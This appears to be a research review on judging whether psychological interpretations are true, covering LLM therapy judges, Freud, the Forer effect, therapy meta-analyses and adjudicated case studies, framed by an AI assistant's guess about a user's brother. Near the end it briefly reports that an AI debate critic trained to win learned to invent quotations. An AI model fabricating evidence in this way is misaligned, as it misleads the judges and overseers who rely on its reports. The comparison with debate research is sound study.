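Other researchers use language models to judge therapists. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had models use a 60-item checklist to judge whether therapists were following a form of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. The items include setting an agenda and reviewing homework. Two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions between them, and the study treated their ratings as correct. The supervisors agreed well with each other on the 10 sessions they both rated (kappa 0.71), but even the best models agreed less well with the supervisors (kappa 0.46 to 0.50).

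Pillai and colleagues also had independent evidence that the scores are meaningful. In a separate trial, one therapist gave some patients CBT and others only supportive conversation. The model they chose scored the CBT sessions higher on all five CBT skills, and four of the differences were statistically significant. In their main study, the model's average score for social skills training rose from 1.3 to 3.2 out of 6 in weeks 7 and 8, when the therapy manual calls for that training. The researchers knew from the study designs which sessions should score higher, so they didn't need another expert's opinion. However, these comparisons don't test whether the therapist understood the patient, because a therapist can follow every step of the manual and still misunderstand the patient.

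The experts agreed much less when they compared two versions of AI-written feedback for therapists. Their average kappa was 0.15 for which version was easier to act on and −0.02 for which was clearer. Between two language models making the same comparisons, the figures were 0.48 and 0.45. The models' higher agreement may only reflect similar preferences in feedback.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as therapists. Another model played the patient, and a third read the whole conversation and scored it from 1 to 6 on five scales. The best of the 12 models tested as therapists averaged 3.83. The "Clinical Accuracy & Competence" scale measures whether the AI therapist uses therapeutic knowledge correctly and suits its methods to the patient, so a high score doesn't mean that what it told the patient about themselves was true.

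To validate the judge, Pombal and colleagues compared its scores with those of four psychologists. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of conversations that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between psychologists, tau ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. If we ignore ties, they ordered between 56% and 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge's tau with individual psychologists ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was low in both cases. One psychologist had low agreement with everyone, but that alone can't show that this psychologist was wrong.

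Each simulated patient in *MindEval* has a written backstory that explains how their symptoms developed, so researchers could check an AI therapist's interpretations against it. This would be a useful test because researchers studying real clients have no known answer to compare against. But a language model wrote the backstories, so an AI therapist might do well only because it learned the same ideas about what makes people unhappy.

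Some researchers also use a model to predict the client's opinion. In *DMT-CBT* (2026), a language model reads a counseling session and predicts how the client would answer a questionnaire about their working relationship with the counselor. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that any score based on clinical guidelines is only a proxy for whether talking to an AI helps patients get better, which they consider extremely hard to measure.

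## Counseling research: the client's agreement and recovery as evidence

A therapist can judge an interpretation by the client's response instead of asking experts whether it is right. The client may agree with it or get better after hearing it. Both seem like good evidence, since clients know more about their own lives than any rater does, and getting better is the purpose of therapy. Psychoanalysts and their critics have argued for about a century over how much agreement or recovery proves.

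### What Freud made of a yes or a no

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, discussed patients' agreement with their analysts in his 1937 paper *Constructions in Analysis*. A construction is the analyst's account of a forgotten part of the patient's early life. In Freud's example, the analyst tells a patient that he had his mother to himself until another baby arrived, that she then went away for a while, and that his feelings toward her became mixed.

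Freud thought that neither a patient's agreement nor his disagreement counted for much as evidence that the analyst was right or wrong. He was replying to a critic who complained that analysts play by the rule "heads I win, tails you lose", because they treat agreement as confirmation and dismiss disagreement as resistance. Freud answered that a patient may say yes because he recognizes the truth, or because agreeing is a convenient way to avoid looking further. A patient may say no out of resistance or because the analyst is wrong, and Freud thought the only safe conclusion from a no was that the analyst's construction was incomplete.

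Freud gave more weight to indirect signs. He wrote that a yes becomes valuable if the patient then produces new memories that complete and extend the construction. With some patients, he also counted worsening symptoms as a sign that the construction was right. The critic's complaint applies to this second rule, because an analyst who can count both improvement and deterioration as support will rarely find out that he was wrong.

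New memories are better evidence than the patient's agreement, since they can contain something the analyst didn't supply. But the patient looks for them with the analyst's suggestion in mind. Suppose an AI assistant says that the user's brother resents having been sent away, and the user then remembers the brother leaving the room when someone passed around photographs from that year. The assistant couldn't have known about the photographs. But if it had suggested grief instead, the user might just as easily have remembered him leaving the room at the hospital.

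Freud thought that critics greatly exaggerated the danger of suggestion, because he believed a wrong construction would leave the patient unmoved. This is hard to verify, as shown by a composite example that Zilcha-Mano and colleagues use to illustrate technique in their systematic review. A client goes quiet, and the therapist asks whether it has to do with the therapist having just looked at the clock. The client doesn't know, but says maybe. The therapist suggests that the client felt uninteresting and alone, and the client then says that the look at the clock was really offensive. Because the therapist mentioned both the clock and the hurt first, a client who had been hurt all along and needed help to say so would sound the same as one who had merely accepted the suggestion.

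A client can at least compare an interpretation with their own feelings, but a user who tells the assistant "yes, that's exactly it" about their brother can compare the claim only with their own idea of him.

### Forer's personality sketch

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment on how easily people accept a description of themselves. He gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a personality test, and a week later handed each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. Without telling them, he had used the same 13 statements in every sketch, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch described them at an average of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and marked an average of about 10 of the 13 statements as true.

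The students weren't necessarily wrong that the sketch fit them. It described someone who needs to be liked and sometimes doubts whether they made the right decision, which is true of almost everybody. Their mistake was to take the fit as a sign that the test had revealed something particular to them. A sketch based on a real analysis of each student could hardly have scored much higher, so their approval couldn't show whether Forer had analyzed anyone.

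Therapists' interpretations are usually more specific than Forer's personality sketch, but not always by much. His students would probably also have agreed with "You want to be close to people and you're afraid they'll turn you away." Therapists could test agreement more fairly by showing clients several interpretations, only one of them written for that client, and asking which one fits. If clients did no better than chance, their agreement would not be evidence for the interpretation. If they did much better, we would know that the interpretation matched how they see themselves, which the agreement of Forer's students could not show. We still would not know whether it was right about their motives.

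### The tally argument

Freud had earlier relied on recovery. In a lecture of 1917 he took up the objection that psychoanalysis works by suggestion, so that patients improve because they believe whatever their analyst tells them. He answered that patients resolve their conflicts only if what the analyst tells them tallies with what is real in them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named this the tally argument, and analyzed it in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Slightly simplified, it goes:

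1. Patients overcome a neurosis (Freud's term for conditions such as phobias and obsessions) only if they gain correct insight into its unconscious causes.
2. Only psychoanalysis can give them that insight.
3. This patient had psychoanalysis and overcame the neurosis.
4. Therefore, the analyst's interpretations gave the patient correct insight.

Grünbaum respected the argument. If the premises were true, recovery would show that the patient had learned something true, and not just something the analyst had talked them into. Even then, an analyst who had offered 50 interpretations wouldn't know which of them were the correct ones. But Grünbaum rejected the premises, for several reasons:

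- Some people recover without treatment. Freud himself conceded in 1926 that analysis often only speeds up a recovery that would have come anyway.
- Other treatments work too. Behavior therapists train patients out of their symptoms without looking for unconscious causes, and comparisons had not shown that psychoanalysis does better.
- Patients may improve because someone pays attention to them and they expect to get well. Analysts had not ruled out that their own successes came about this way.

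He concluded that what happens between analyst and patient cannot by itself confirm Freud's theory, and that the theory needed tests outside the consulting room.

Recovery might still be some evidence. Suppose that 60% of clients recover after a true interpretation and 50% after a false one. A recovery then multiplies the odds that the interpretation was true by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises an even chance to about 55%. If the first premise of the tally argument were true, the 50% would be zero. Nobody has measured either figure, because that would require knowing which interpretations were true.

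The brother's case has the same problem. Suppose the user believes the assistant and writes the brother a kind letter about the year at the aunt's, and the brother starts calling again. A kind letter might have worked just as well if he had been grieving.

### Stories that help whether or not they are true

The psychoanalyst Donald Spence made a related distinction in *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982). An account has historical truth if it matches what happened, and narrative truth if it is coherent, has no awkward gaps and satisfies the people telling and hearing it. Spence argued that analysts often produce narrative truth and mistake it for historical truth. The analyst helps patients join up fragments of memory, and after enough retelling neither can easily say which parts the patient remembered and which the analyst added.

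Freud wrote in a 1937 paper that a patient who becomes firmly convinced of a construction benefits as much from it as from a recovered memory. If the conviction itself produces the benefit, a false construction that convinces the patient might help too, and recovery is then no longer evidence that the construction is true.

Some therapists reply that a useful story is all therapy needs. Roy Schafer, another psychoanalyst, described analysis as patients learning to retell their lives in new ways, and there may be several good retellings of the same life. This position is reasonable when the story is about the client and is meant to help the client live better. Someone who comes to believe "I give up on people too early" may phone a friend once more than she otherwise would, and benefit from it, even if the belief is wrong about why she gave up before.

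It is a poor defense of the assistant's reply, because a story about the brother also affects the brother. If the user decides the brother is resentful and leaves him alone for a year when he is actually ill, the story has comforted the user but harmed the brother. An overseer can reasonably reward an assistant for being helpful, but shouldn't record that helpfulness as accuracy.

### Do clients improve more when therapists interpret more?

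Most research on interpretation measures how much therapists interpret, not whether they are right. In their systematic review, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues collected 18 samples with 1,011 patients. The studies were too different to average, so the reviewers scored each finding as positive, neutral or negative:

| When the result was measured | Studies | Patients | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
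| During the session | 6 | 88 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After the session | 4 | 288 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| At the end of treatment | 12 | 866 | 9 | 19 | 3 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Results during the session include whether clients express more emotion or show more insight. After the session, researchers mainly asked how good the working relationship was, and at the end of treatment they measured symptoms, functioning or satisfaction with life. Half of the findings in the first two rows are positive, but fewer than a third of those in the last row are. Therapists see a client's reaction during the session first, but it may be a poor guide to whether the client will get better.

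Even the evidence from reactions is weaker than it looks, because all ten positive scores in the first row come from three studies with a total of 31 patients. The review also includes a case study in which researchers compared interpretations with open questions that invited the client to think about the reasons for a feeling or behavior. Interpretations produced no more insight than the questions did. An open question makes no claim, so a client can gain insight without the therapist having been right about anything.

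The reviewers scored results at the end of treatment fairly generously. They gave three of the nine positive scores for results that were not statistically significant, or for no correlation with outcome. One was for a correlation of 0.55 in a study of eight patients. The other two came from a study in which 34 patients rated interpretation as the most helpful thing their therapists did. The reviewers apparently gave one score for that rating, counting the patients' approval as an outcome, and the other for a weak link between the rating and improvement, which the patients also rated themselves.

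Counting findings in this way can also hide a real effect, because small studies often miss one. Several of the same researchers therefore averaged the comparable results in *Is the Use of Interpretations Associated With Treatment Outcome?* (Zilcha-Mano, Keefe and colleagues, 2023). Across 16 effect sizes from 897 patients, they found a correlation of −0.23, meaning that clients whose therapists interpreted more tended to have fewer symptoms afterward.

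The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 16 studies averaged about 56 patients each. If the true correlation is 0.23, a study of that size has only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant result, so many neutral findings are expected. Simply Psychology's *Association Between Interpretations and Psychotherapy Outcome*, a summary of the meta-analysis, also says the meta-analysis included measures of psychodynamic technique in general, while the systematic review excluded studies of how closely therapists followed a psychodynamic treatment. The summary gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.11 and reports moderate variation between studies.

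A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the differences between clients' outcomes, and it may not be specific to interpretation. *Does technique matter?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 13 studies of techniques from several kinds of therapy, reports a correlation of 0.19 between using more of these techniques and a better outcome.

It is also unclear whether interpretations affect how well clients do or whether clients' progress affects how much therapists interpret. Therapists may interpret more when a client is already doing well and seems ready to hear it, but they may also interpret more when they are stuck. In one study in the systematic review, therapists used more interpretations in ten cases that went badly than in ten that went well. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that some therapists interpret more because the client isn't taking the interpretations in.

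### Accuracy against mere use

If true interpretations helped more than false ones, we might expect accuracy to predict recovery better than frequency does. The meta-analysis can't settle this. According to Simply Psychology, 87.5% of the studies (14 of 16) measured how often or how intensively therapists interpreted. Of the other two, one measured how competently therapists interpreted and one measured accuracy or quality. The researchers found no significant difference between types of measure, but with only one accuracy study, they could have detected only a very large difference.

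The accuracy study is probably the 1988 one, which defined "accuracy" as a match with a formulation. Its correlation of 0.44 looks much larger than 0.23, but with only 43 patients the difference could easily be due to chance.

The other 14 studies counted a therapist's interpretations whether or not they were correct, so a therapist who offered ten wrong ones in a session would have scored higher than one who offered a single correct one. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues sensibly advise therapists to put accuracy ahead of frequency, but very little of the evidence they review tests that advice.

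### A trial that left out one kind of interpretation

Random assignment deals with the problem of cause and effect, because therapists no longer choose which clients hear more interpretations. In *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, Høglend, Amlo and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 100 patients to a year of weekly therapy with or without transference interpretations, which are interpretations of how the patient relates to the therapist. Many psychoanalysts have considered these the most important kind.

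Patients in the comparison group still heard many other interpretations. In the researchers' example, a patient has a headache and complains about a colleague who leaves work to others. A therapist in either group could suggest that the patient finds it hard to confront the colleague and that the headache builds up as a result. Only therapists in the transference group could add that the patient might also feel the therapist isn't doing enough.

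Seven experienced therapists treated patients in both groups, after up to four years of training in both methods. Raters who didn't know which group each patient was in listened to recordings to confirm that the treatments differed. On their scale of transference techniques, the sessions averaged 8.1 in one group and 0.9 in the other.

Both groups improved by about the same amount. On a 100-point scale of how well people manage relationships, emotions and problems, the average rose from 62.9 to 69.7 with transference interpretations and from 63.3 to 69.4 without them. The trial was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from therapy. The patients' main problems had lasted about nine years on average, so they were less likely to have all faded within the year without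 treatment. But people tend to seek help when they are at their worst, so some patients might have improved anyway.

The 44 patients with less mature relationships did better with transference interpretations, by 3.2 points, while the others did slightly worse. Høglend and colleagues had expected the interpretations to help most where patients had a history of stable, mutual relationships. The 3.2-point difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), but the researchers had chosen a looser threshold of 0.10 for such comparisons because the groups were small. Results from other studies in the systematic review are mixed, so this finding needs replication.

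The trial is much better evidence than any correlation about whether interpretations help patients, though it tested only one kind. It provides little evidence about whether those interpretations were true. The patient with the headache may have resented the therapist but gained nothing from hearing so, or may never have felt any resentment but found it useful that the therapist was willing to talk about it. The average result counts a little against the tally argument, because patients who never heard what many analysts regarded as the essential insight recovered about as well as those who did. But some of them may have worked it out for themselves.

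### When clients' accounts and their symptoms disagree

This report has so far treated agreement and recovery as separate kinds of evidence. If the clients who found therapy helpful were also the ones who improved, a therapist could at least use one as a sign of the other. *How do we know whether treatment has failed?* (McLeod, Stänicke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they were the same clients, using 50 people aged 13 to 16 who had up to ten weeks of school counseling.

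The young people filled in a ten-item questionnaire about their distress before and after counseling. Researchers who were not therapists also interviewed them about what had helped and what hadn't. Three raters read the interviews and scored how helpful the counseling seemed, from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely. These scores correlated only weakly (0.14) with the change in distress.

| | Account at or above the median for helpfulness | Account below the median |
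|---|---|---|
| Distress clearly improved | 10 | 6 |
| Distress did not clearly improve | 16 | 18 |

The two measures conflict for 22 of the 50 people (44%), partly because of how the researchers divided the group. They put 26 people in the "helpful" half but only 16 had clearly improved, so at least 10 people (20%) would have been mismatched even if the most improved had all given the most positive accounts. If the two measures were unrelated, we would expect a mismatch of about 51%. The observed 44% is much closer to that than to the 20% minimum, and corresponds to a kappa of only 0.13.

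Either the questionnaire or the interview could be inaccurate. McLeod and colleagues point out that clients judge therapy by things the questionnaire leaves out, such as getting on better with their families. Some clients report more distress after therapy because they have become more willing to admit to it. Others may tell an interviewer that counseling helped because it seems polite to say so. The researchers recommend using several sources of information rather than simply replacing the questionnaire with the interview.

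Helpfulness in these accounts did correlate with other things the young people had reported, at 0.45 with their satisfaction and 0.42 with how much empathy they had felt from the counselor. When someone says that a conversation helped, they may largely mean that the other person understood and cared. But a user could feel well understood by an assistant that was completely wrong about the brother.

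The counselors in this study mostly listened and reflected feelings back, and didn't specialize in interpretation, so the study tests clients' accounts of whether counseling helped, not their judgment of whether a particular explanation was right. Clients seem unlikely to be much better at judging explanations, since they can at least observe whether they feel less distressed.

### What a test of truth would need

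The designs bear on different claims:

| Design | Acceptance | Benefit | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forer's identical sketches | Yes | No | No, since the statements fit almost anyone |
| Correlations between use of interpretations and outcome | Only where clients rated helpfulness | Weakly, since the cause is unclear | No |
| Høglend's randomized trial | No | Yes, for one kind of interpretation | No |
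| McLeod's comparison of interviews and symptoms | Yes, of the counseling as a whole | Yes, by a questionnaire | No |

To fill the last column, researchers would have to compare true interpretations with false ones, but they can't tell which of a real client's interpretations are true. They could try the comparison with small matters whose causes they control. For example, they could make some volunteers irritable by keeping them waiting and others by playing an annoying noise, then offer each volunteer either the right explanation or the wrong one. If volunteers accepted the right explanation more often, their agreement would be some evidence that an explanation was right. If the right explanation also calmed them down faster, recovery would be evidence too. Explaining an irritable afternoon is very different from explaining a brother's silence, but the experiment would at least provide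 measured figures in place of the 60% and 50% invented above.

### Offering an interpretation as a guess

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues describe one way to follow the advice to offer interpretations tentatively. The therapist begins with empathy, offers the guess with a phrase such as "I think that maybe", and ends with empathy again. Freud gave similar advice in 1937, when he called a construction a conjecture that the analyst should neither press on the patient nor argue about.

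The evidence that tentative wording helps clients is thin. The main study that Zilcha-Mano and colleagues cite for it, Leibovich et al. (2020), concerns one patient. *Il ruolo dell'interpretazione sull'outcome delle psicoterapie psicodinamiche*, an Italian undergraduate thesis by Dalla Torre (2024), describes the study. The patient was a depressed woman in her twenties who had 16 weeks of therapy. The researchers coded 19 interpretations from three sessions for whether the therapist was supportive and collaborative and gave the patient hope. The therapist became better at this, and the patient's symptoms improved. But many patients improve over 16 weeks, and the study did not compare her with a similar patient who was given the same interpretations as flat statements. Tentative wording was also only one part of the supportive style the researchers studied.

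A better argument for the advice doesn't depend on whether clients recover. Dalla Torre relays the psychiatrist Glen Gabbard's view that a therapist who offers a possibility avoids sounding like an authority and leaves the patient room to see things differently. A client's yes is stronger evidence when the client finds it easy to say no. Suppose that clients accept 90% of true interpretations and 80% of false ones when the therapist sounds certain. A yes then multiplies the odds that an interpretation is true by only about 1.1. If tentative wording lowered those figures to 80% and 40%, a yes would double the odds. These numbers are made up, and the wording might have less effect than that. An empathetic guess may even be harder to turn down than a blunt claim, because rejecting it can feel ungrateful.

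Zilcha-Mano and colleagues also advise therapists to watch what clients do with an interpretation. A client may reject it, accept it but never use it, or take it up and develop it. This advice is close to Freud's preference for new memories over a plain yes, and it has the same weakness, because people can also develop a false idea at length.

None of this makes the guess more likely to be true, but tentative wording is more honest when the evidence is weak. The user can't confirm what the brother feels, but "he may resent it" gives the user more reason to ask him than "he resents it" does.

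## Counseling research: single cases argued before judges

A randomized trial can show that a therapy helps patients on average, but not whether it helped a particular patient, because a control group can't show how that patient would have done without it. *Hermeneutic Single Case Efficacy Design* (Elliott, 2002) proposed a way to argue about one client at a time. ("Hermeneutic" means interpretive.) Researchers use it to decide whether the client changed and whether therapy was responsible. Like the question of whether resentment stopped the brother's calls, the second question depends on what would have happened otherwise.

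### The record and the two sides

Elliott, in *Hermeneutic Single-Case Efficacy Design*, a later overview, describes the procedure as researchers now practice it:

1. They collect a "rich case record". It includes questionnaires from the start and end of therapy, weekly ratings of the client's main problems, and forms on which the client says what helped in each session. Someone other than the therapist should interview the client about what has changed and why.
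2. The affirmative side argues that the client changed and that therapy was largely responsible. It needs at least two kinds of evidence for the link, such as the client giving therapy the credit, or a problem easing in the week after a session about it.
3. The skeptic side goes through a fixed list of eight rival explanations.
4. Each side rebuts the other and writes a closing summary.
5. Judges, usually three or more, read everything and give their verdicts.

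According to the first four rival explanations, nothing important improved. The change may be trivial or for the worse, it may be a statistical error, the client may be trying to please the therapist or researcher, or the client may report improvement because people expect it after therapy. According to the other four, the change is real but has another cause. That cause may be the client's own efforts or natural recovery, an event such as a new job, a biological factor such as medication, or the experience of taking part in research.

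Elliott compares the ideal evidence to a dent in a parked car. If the dent is shaped like a bumper and has white paint in it, the owner knows roughly what hit the car without having seen it happen. Changes in people seldom show their cause so clearly. A client in the 2002 paper, whom Elliott calls Paul, spent months of therapy talking about relatives who had died and then found that he could cry at their graves. This links the change to the therapy fairly clearly, but his nephew had also just died, which might explain the crying.

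### Paul's case

Paul was 49 and depressed, and had lost his mother, father and brother in quick succession ten years earlier. He had 39 sessions. Lower scores are better on all three of his measures:

| Measure | Before | End of therapy | Six months later | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own main problems | 4.44 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 0.53 |
| General symptoms | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
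| Problems with other people | 1.69 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

By the end of therapy, only Paul's first measure had improved by more than the smallest change Elliott counts as reliable. Elliott set the threshold for each measure so that an unchanged client would cross it 20% of the time. With three measures, an unchanged client would cross at least one threshold 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so he normally requires a reliable change on two. The first measure also passed a much stricter threshold, and Elliott concluded that the change was real but limited.

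The evidence that therapy caused the change is weaker. Elliott found three of the five kinds of evidence he looked for: Paul credited therapy, the sessions he had marked as helpful matched the changes he later described, and problems that had lasted many years had eased. But the first two rest on Paul's own account. As for the third, his ratings dropped sharply after the first session, which Elliott considered too early for therapy to have worked, and Paul had recently talked to a friend with similar losses and felt less alone.

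The other two kinds of evidence came from comparing the timing of events in therapy with Paul's weekly ratings, and neither gave much support. Two of the 63 correlations between the therapist's techniques and changes in the ratings were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce about three. Paul's ratings also got worse after helpful sessions almost as often as they got better. Elliott concluded that therapy mattered alongside other influences. That conclusion is plausible, but little of the evidence for it is independent of what Paul believed.

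Elliott had interviewed Paul, argued both sides and reached the verdict himself. He suspected that Paul might have held back criticism out of deference to a successful man of about his own age. He suggested that, in future, separate teams could argue the two sides before a "research jury".

### The man who was afraid of bridges

*An adjudicated hermeneutic single-case efficacy design study of experiential therapy for panic/phobia* (Elliott, Partyka and colleagues, 2009) describes one such case, a 61-year-old man given the name George. He had panic attacks linked to bridges and heights, and cognitive behavioral therapy had not helped him. In a blog post about the study, *aHSCED study finally published* (2009), Elliott recalls that the team expected a difficult case, partly because his research suggested that therapies like his might work less well for anxiety. Elliott himself treated George,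 using a therapy that focuses on the client's emotions. After 23 of a possible 40 sessions, George was satisfied and stopped.

Two graduate students argued that George had changed because of therapy, and two argued the opposite. The three judges were well-known researchers from different traditions: Stanley Messer (psychodynamic), Jeanne Watson (humanistic) and Louis Castonguay (cognitive-behavioral). They sided with the students who credited therapy.

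The mix of traditions makes the verdict more convincing, since Castonguay had no obvious reason to favor a humanistic therapy over the kind that had failed. But all three judges were psychotherapy researchers, who probably already believed that therapy often works. A panel that included a statistician or a doctor might have been harder to persuade.

Benelli, De Carlo and colleagues reviewed 13 such studies in *Hermeneutic Single Case Efficacy Design* (2015) and reported two complaints from participants. The judges thought yes-or-no questions oversimplified the case. The students, particularly the skeptics, disliked having to support only one side, so both teams ended up examining the evidence for and against.

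The skeptics were in an awkward position because they had to argue that a professor's own therapy had failed. Benelli and colleagues point out that Elliott was the therapist, a professor teaching students on the research team, and one of the originators of the therapy. He helped to assemble the record, checked the affirmative side's arguments and chose the judges. The student who had interviewed George then argued for the affirmative side. None of this means that the verdict was wrong. The researchers published the record, the arguments and the judges' opinions online, so readers can reach their own verdict.

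### How sure a judge has to be

*Developing the Adjudicated Case Study Method* (Stephen and Elliott, 2011) explains that the procedure borrows its burden of proof from law. The affirmative side has the burden, so it speaks first and the skeptic speaks last. If the judges can't decide, the claim fails. An overseer could put the same burden on an AI assistant, which would then have to support its claim that the brother is resentful before anyone had to disprove it.

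Stephen and Elliott also compare three legal standards of proof, which they express as probabilities:

- "Preponderance of the evidence", common in civil cases, means more than 50%.
- "Clear and convincing evidence", which American courts use in some serious civil cases such as child custody, means more than 80%.
- "Beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, means more than 95%.

They chose 80% because they considered 50% too lenient and 95% too strict for decisions about individual clients. In 2002, Elliott had described the same 80% as "beyond a reasonable doubt". The choice of figure depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A user about to accuse their brother of resentment should want more certainty than one only deciding whether to ring him.

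Stephen and Elliott mistakenly treat the 95% standard as equivalent to the usual test of statistical significance, p < 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if nothing has changed, not the chance that nothing has changed. Imagine 100 clients, 20 of whom have changed, and a test at the 20% level that detects 16 of them. It will also flag 16 of the 80 unchanged clients, so only half of the 32 clients it flags have changed. A judge who is 80% sure that a client changed is therefore claiming much more than a questionnaire result with p < 0.2 shows.

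A standard of proof is also only as reliable as the judge's estimate of how likely the claim is. A judge who mistook the cousin's five stories for independent evidence would find the brother's resentment proved even by the criminal standard.

A single probability can also hide whether a judge saw a large change or was just sure of a small one. Stephen, Elliott and Macleod (2011), in *Person-centred therapy with a client experiencing social anxiety difficulties*, therefore asked judges how much a client had changed and, separately, how sure they were. They chose the client, a 40-year-old woman they call Lucy, because her outcome was unclear. The judges decided that she had changed "considerably" but not "substantially", and that therapy had contributed considerably. MacLeod and Stephen (2012), in *Judges’ Opinions*, reproduce a form from another case that divides the question in a similar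 way. The judge first picks a category, such as a clearly good outcome, and then marks a certainty between 0% and 100%.

Researchers then have to combine the judges' answers. If three judges are 90%, 85% and 30% sure, the average is 68%, which fails the 80% standard, but the median is 85%, which passes. Stephen and colleagues recommend the median because it represents the majority. The median is reasonable for reaching a verdict, but readers should also see the 30% answer, since that judge may have noticed something the others missed.

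### How much the procedure varies

Benelli and colleagues found that researchers had settled on much the same kinds of record but not on who should argue or judge. Their tables show the range:

- Ten of the 13 studies had outside judges. Eight of these had three judges, one had two and one had four. The judges ranged from prominent researchers to first-year postgraduates.
- The other three had no outside judges. In one of them, a single person was the therapist, researcher, author and judge.
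- Separate teams argued the two sides in five studies. In the other eight, one person or team prepared both.

Benelli and colleagues accept some variety because researchers have different resources, but they see strong advantages in separate teams and a panel of judges. They also suggest that judges might do better to agree on one verdict, as a jury does. This would make results tidier, but the judges would lose their independence, which is much of the reason for having three.

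Eight of the 13 cases had good outcomes, one had a moderately good outcome, four had mixed or unclear outcomes, and none was a plain failure. Therapy may have helped most of these clients, but researchers may also have picked promising cases, or the procedure may favor the affirmative side. Elliott is an author of six of the 13 studies, so those six are not fully independent tests of his method. *Extending the Boundaries of Systematic Case Study Research* (Elliott, Stephen and Robinson, 2021) describes eight later cases, including poor-outcome cases in which the affirmative side had to prove that the client had got worse. Such cases make it easier to see whether judges will find against a therapy.

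### Compared with AI debate

This procedure looks much like AI debate, but the two differ in several ways that affect how far anyone can trust a verdict:

| | Adjudicated case study | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the sides | Researchers, who often write both themselves | Usually researchers, though in some versions a debater chooses its own answer |
| The record | Fixed before the arguments start, and open to both sides and the judges | Often a fixed text, which the judge may see only in quotations |
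| Degrees of belief | Judges state them in some studies | Judges state them in some experiments |
| Scoring of verdicts | Sometimes compared with later follow-up data | Usually scored against a hidden answer |
| Reward for winning | None | Yes, when developers train the debaters |

One person who writes both sides can overlook the same objection twice, as two copies of one model can. Lucy's case had some protection against this. The researcher who wrote both arguments had a law degree and had not yet made up her mind about the outcome. Her supervisor also checked the documents before they went to the judges, though he was not an outsider, since he had invented the method.

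The judges in Lucy's case had the record, including a transcript of her interview at the end of therapy. This makes quotations easy to check, but it also raises doubts about how much the arguments add, since AI debate helped little when the judge could see everything. The arguments may still help judges navigate a long file. Researchers could test whether the arguments change the verdict by giving some judges only the record. Stephen and Elliott acknowledge that nobody had yet studied in detail how judges in these cases decide.

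Therapists find it uncomfortable to look hard for the weakest point in a case about a real client, and with no reward for winning, they have no incentive to do it. Stephen and Elliott put a disclaimer on both sides' arguments, and a supervisor checks the skeptic's text for wording that might invalidate the client's experience. At a hearing that used a related method, the critic declined to be adversarial, and two of the judges found this a problem. A verdict for the affirmative side is weaker evidence if the skeptic held back. But without a reward for winning, the advocates also have little to gain by misleading the judge, whereas an AI critic trained to win learned to invent quotations.

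### Were the judges right?

Researchers have come closest to scoring the verdicts by comparing them with what happened later. Elliott and colleagues collected follow-up data on George after the judges had decided, and Benelli and colleagues describe these data as a way to validate the verdicts. In Lucy's case, the researchers withheld the six-month follow-up until the judges had finished, then asked them to confirm or adjust their decisions.

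This is a fair test of whether an improvement lasted. It is a weaker test of whether the client had changed by the end of therapy, because someone can improve and then relapse. It provides almost no evidence about the cause. If George still crosses bridges two years later, therapy may have cured him, or he may have had to drive over one every day for a new job. Paul's follow-up has the same problem. Six months after therapy, all three of his measures had improved reliably, which seems to support Elliott's verdict, but by then he had also survived a life-threatening illness, which he said had made him appreciate what was important.

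None of these studies can show that the judges were right about the cause, because that would require knowing how the same client would have fared without therapy. A randomized trial could at least check many verdicts together. Suppose 60 of 100 treated clients recover, compared with 30 of 100 on a waiting list. If therapy never prevents a recovery, it caused about 30 of the 60 recoveries. Judges who said it caused 55 of them would be wrong about roughly 25, though nobody could tell which ones.

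An overseer has no such comparison group for the brother, and the record is much poorer and includes nothing from the brother himself. The fixed list of rival explanations would still be useful. A skeptic would first ask whether he had changed at all, since he may never have called much and the mother may have passed on his news. If he did stop calling, the skeptic would then consider illness, a quarrel over the house, a new job and grief. An assistant could work through a list like this before replying, and name resentment as the reason only if the user's message gave grounds for ruling out the others.

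## Outside records as a check on claims about a person's past

The judges in the case studies never found out whether they were right about what had caused a client's improvement. Claims about events are sometimes easier to check, because somebody else was there. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget clearly remembered a man trying to kidnap him from his pram when he was two, and his nanny chasing the man away. When Piaget was 15, the nanny confessed to the family that the attempt had never happened. She felt guilty about the story and the watch she had received as a reward.

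Chu, Frey and colleagues (1999) retell this story in *Memories of Childhood Abuse* as an example of a false memory. The story also shows why corroboration has to be independent. Until the nanny confessed, Piaget's parents would probably have confirmed the kidnapping to anyone who asked, but they had heard about it from her.

Most claims about childhood are never settled this way. But if researchers can check even a few claims of a given type, they can compare the sources those claims came from. The best-known example concerns adults who report childhood sexual abuse. Some say they forgot the abuse completely and remembered it years later. In the 1990s, psychologists argued bitterly over whether these recovered memories were genuine or had been suggested by therapists.

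### Patients who looked for proof

Chu and colleagues interviewed 90 women in a hospital unit for trauma-related disorders. Of these, 25 said there had been a time when they did not remember their sexual abuse at all. Nineteen of the 25 had tried to confirm the abuse, and 17 of those (89%) said another person had confirmed it. Only two of the 25 had first remembered the abuse in a therapy session, and 21 said nobody had suggested it to them beforehand. Chu and colleagues concluded that people do not usually recover such memories through psychotherapy, and that independent corroboration often exists.

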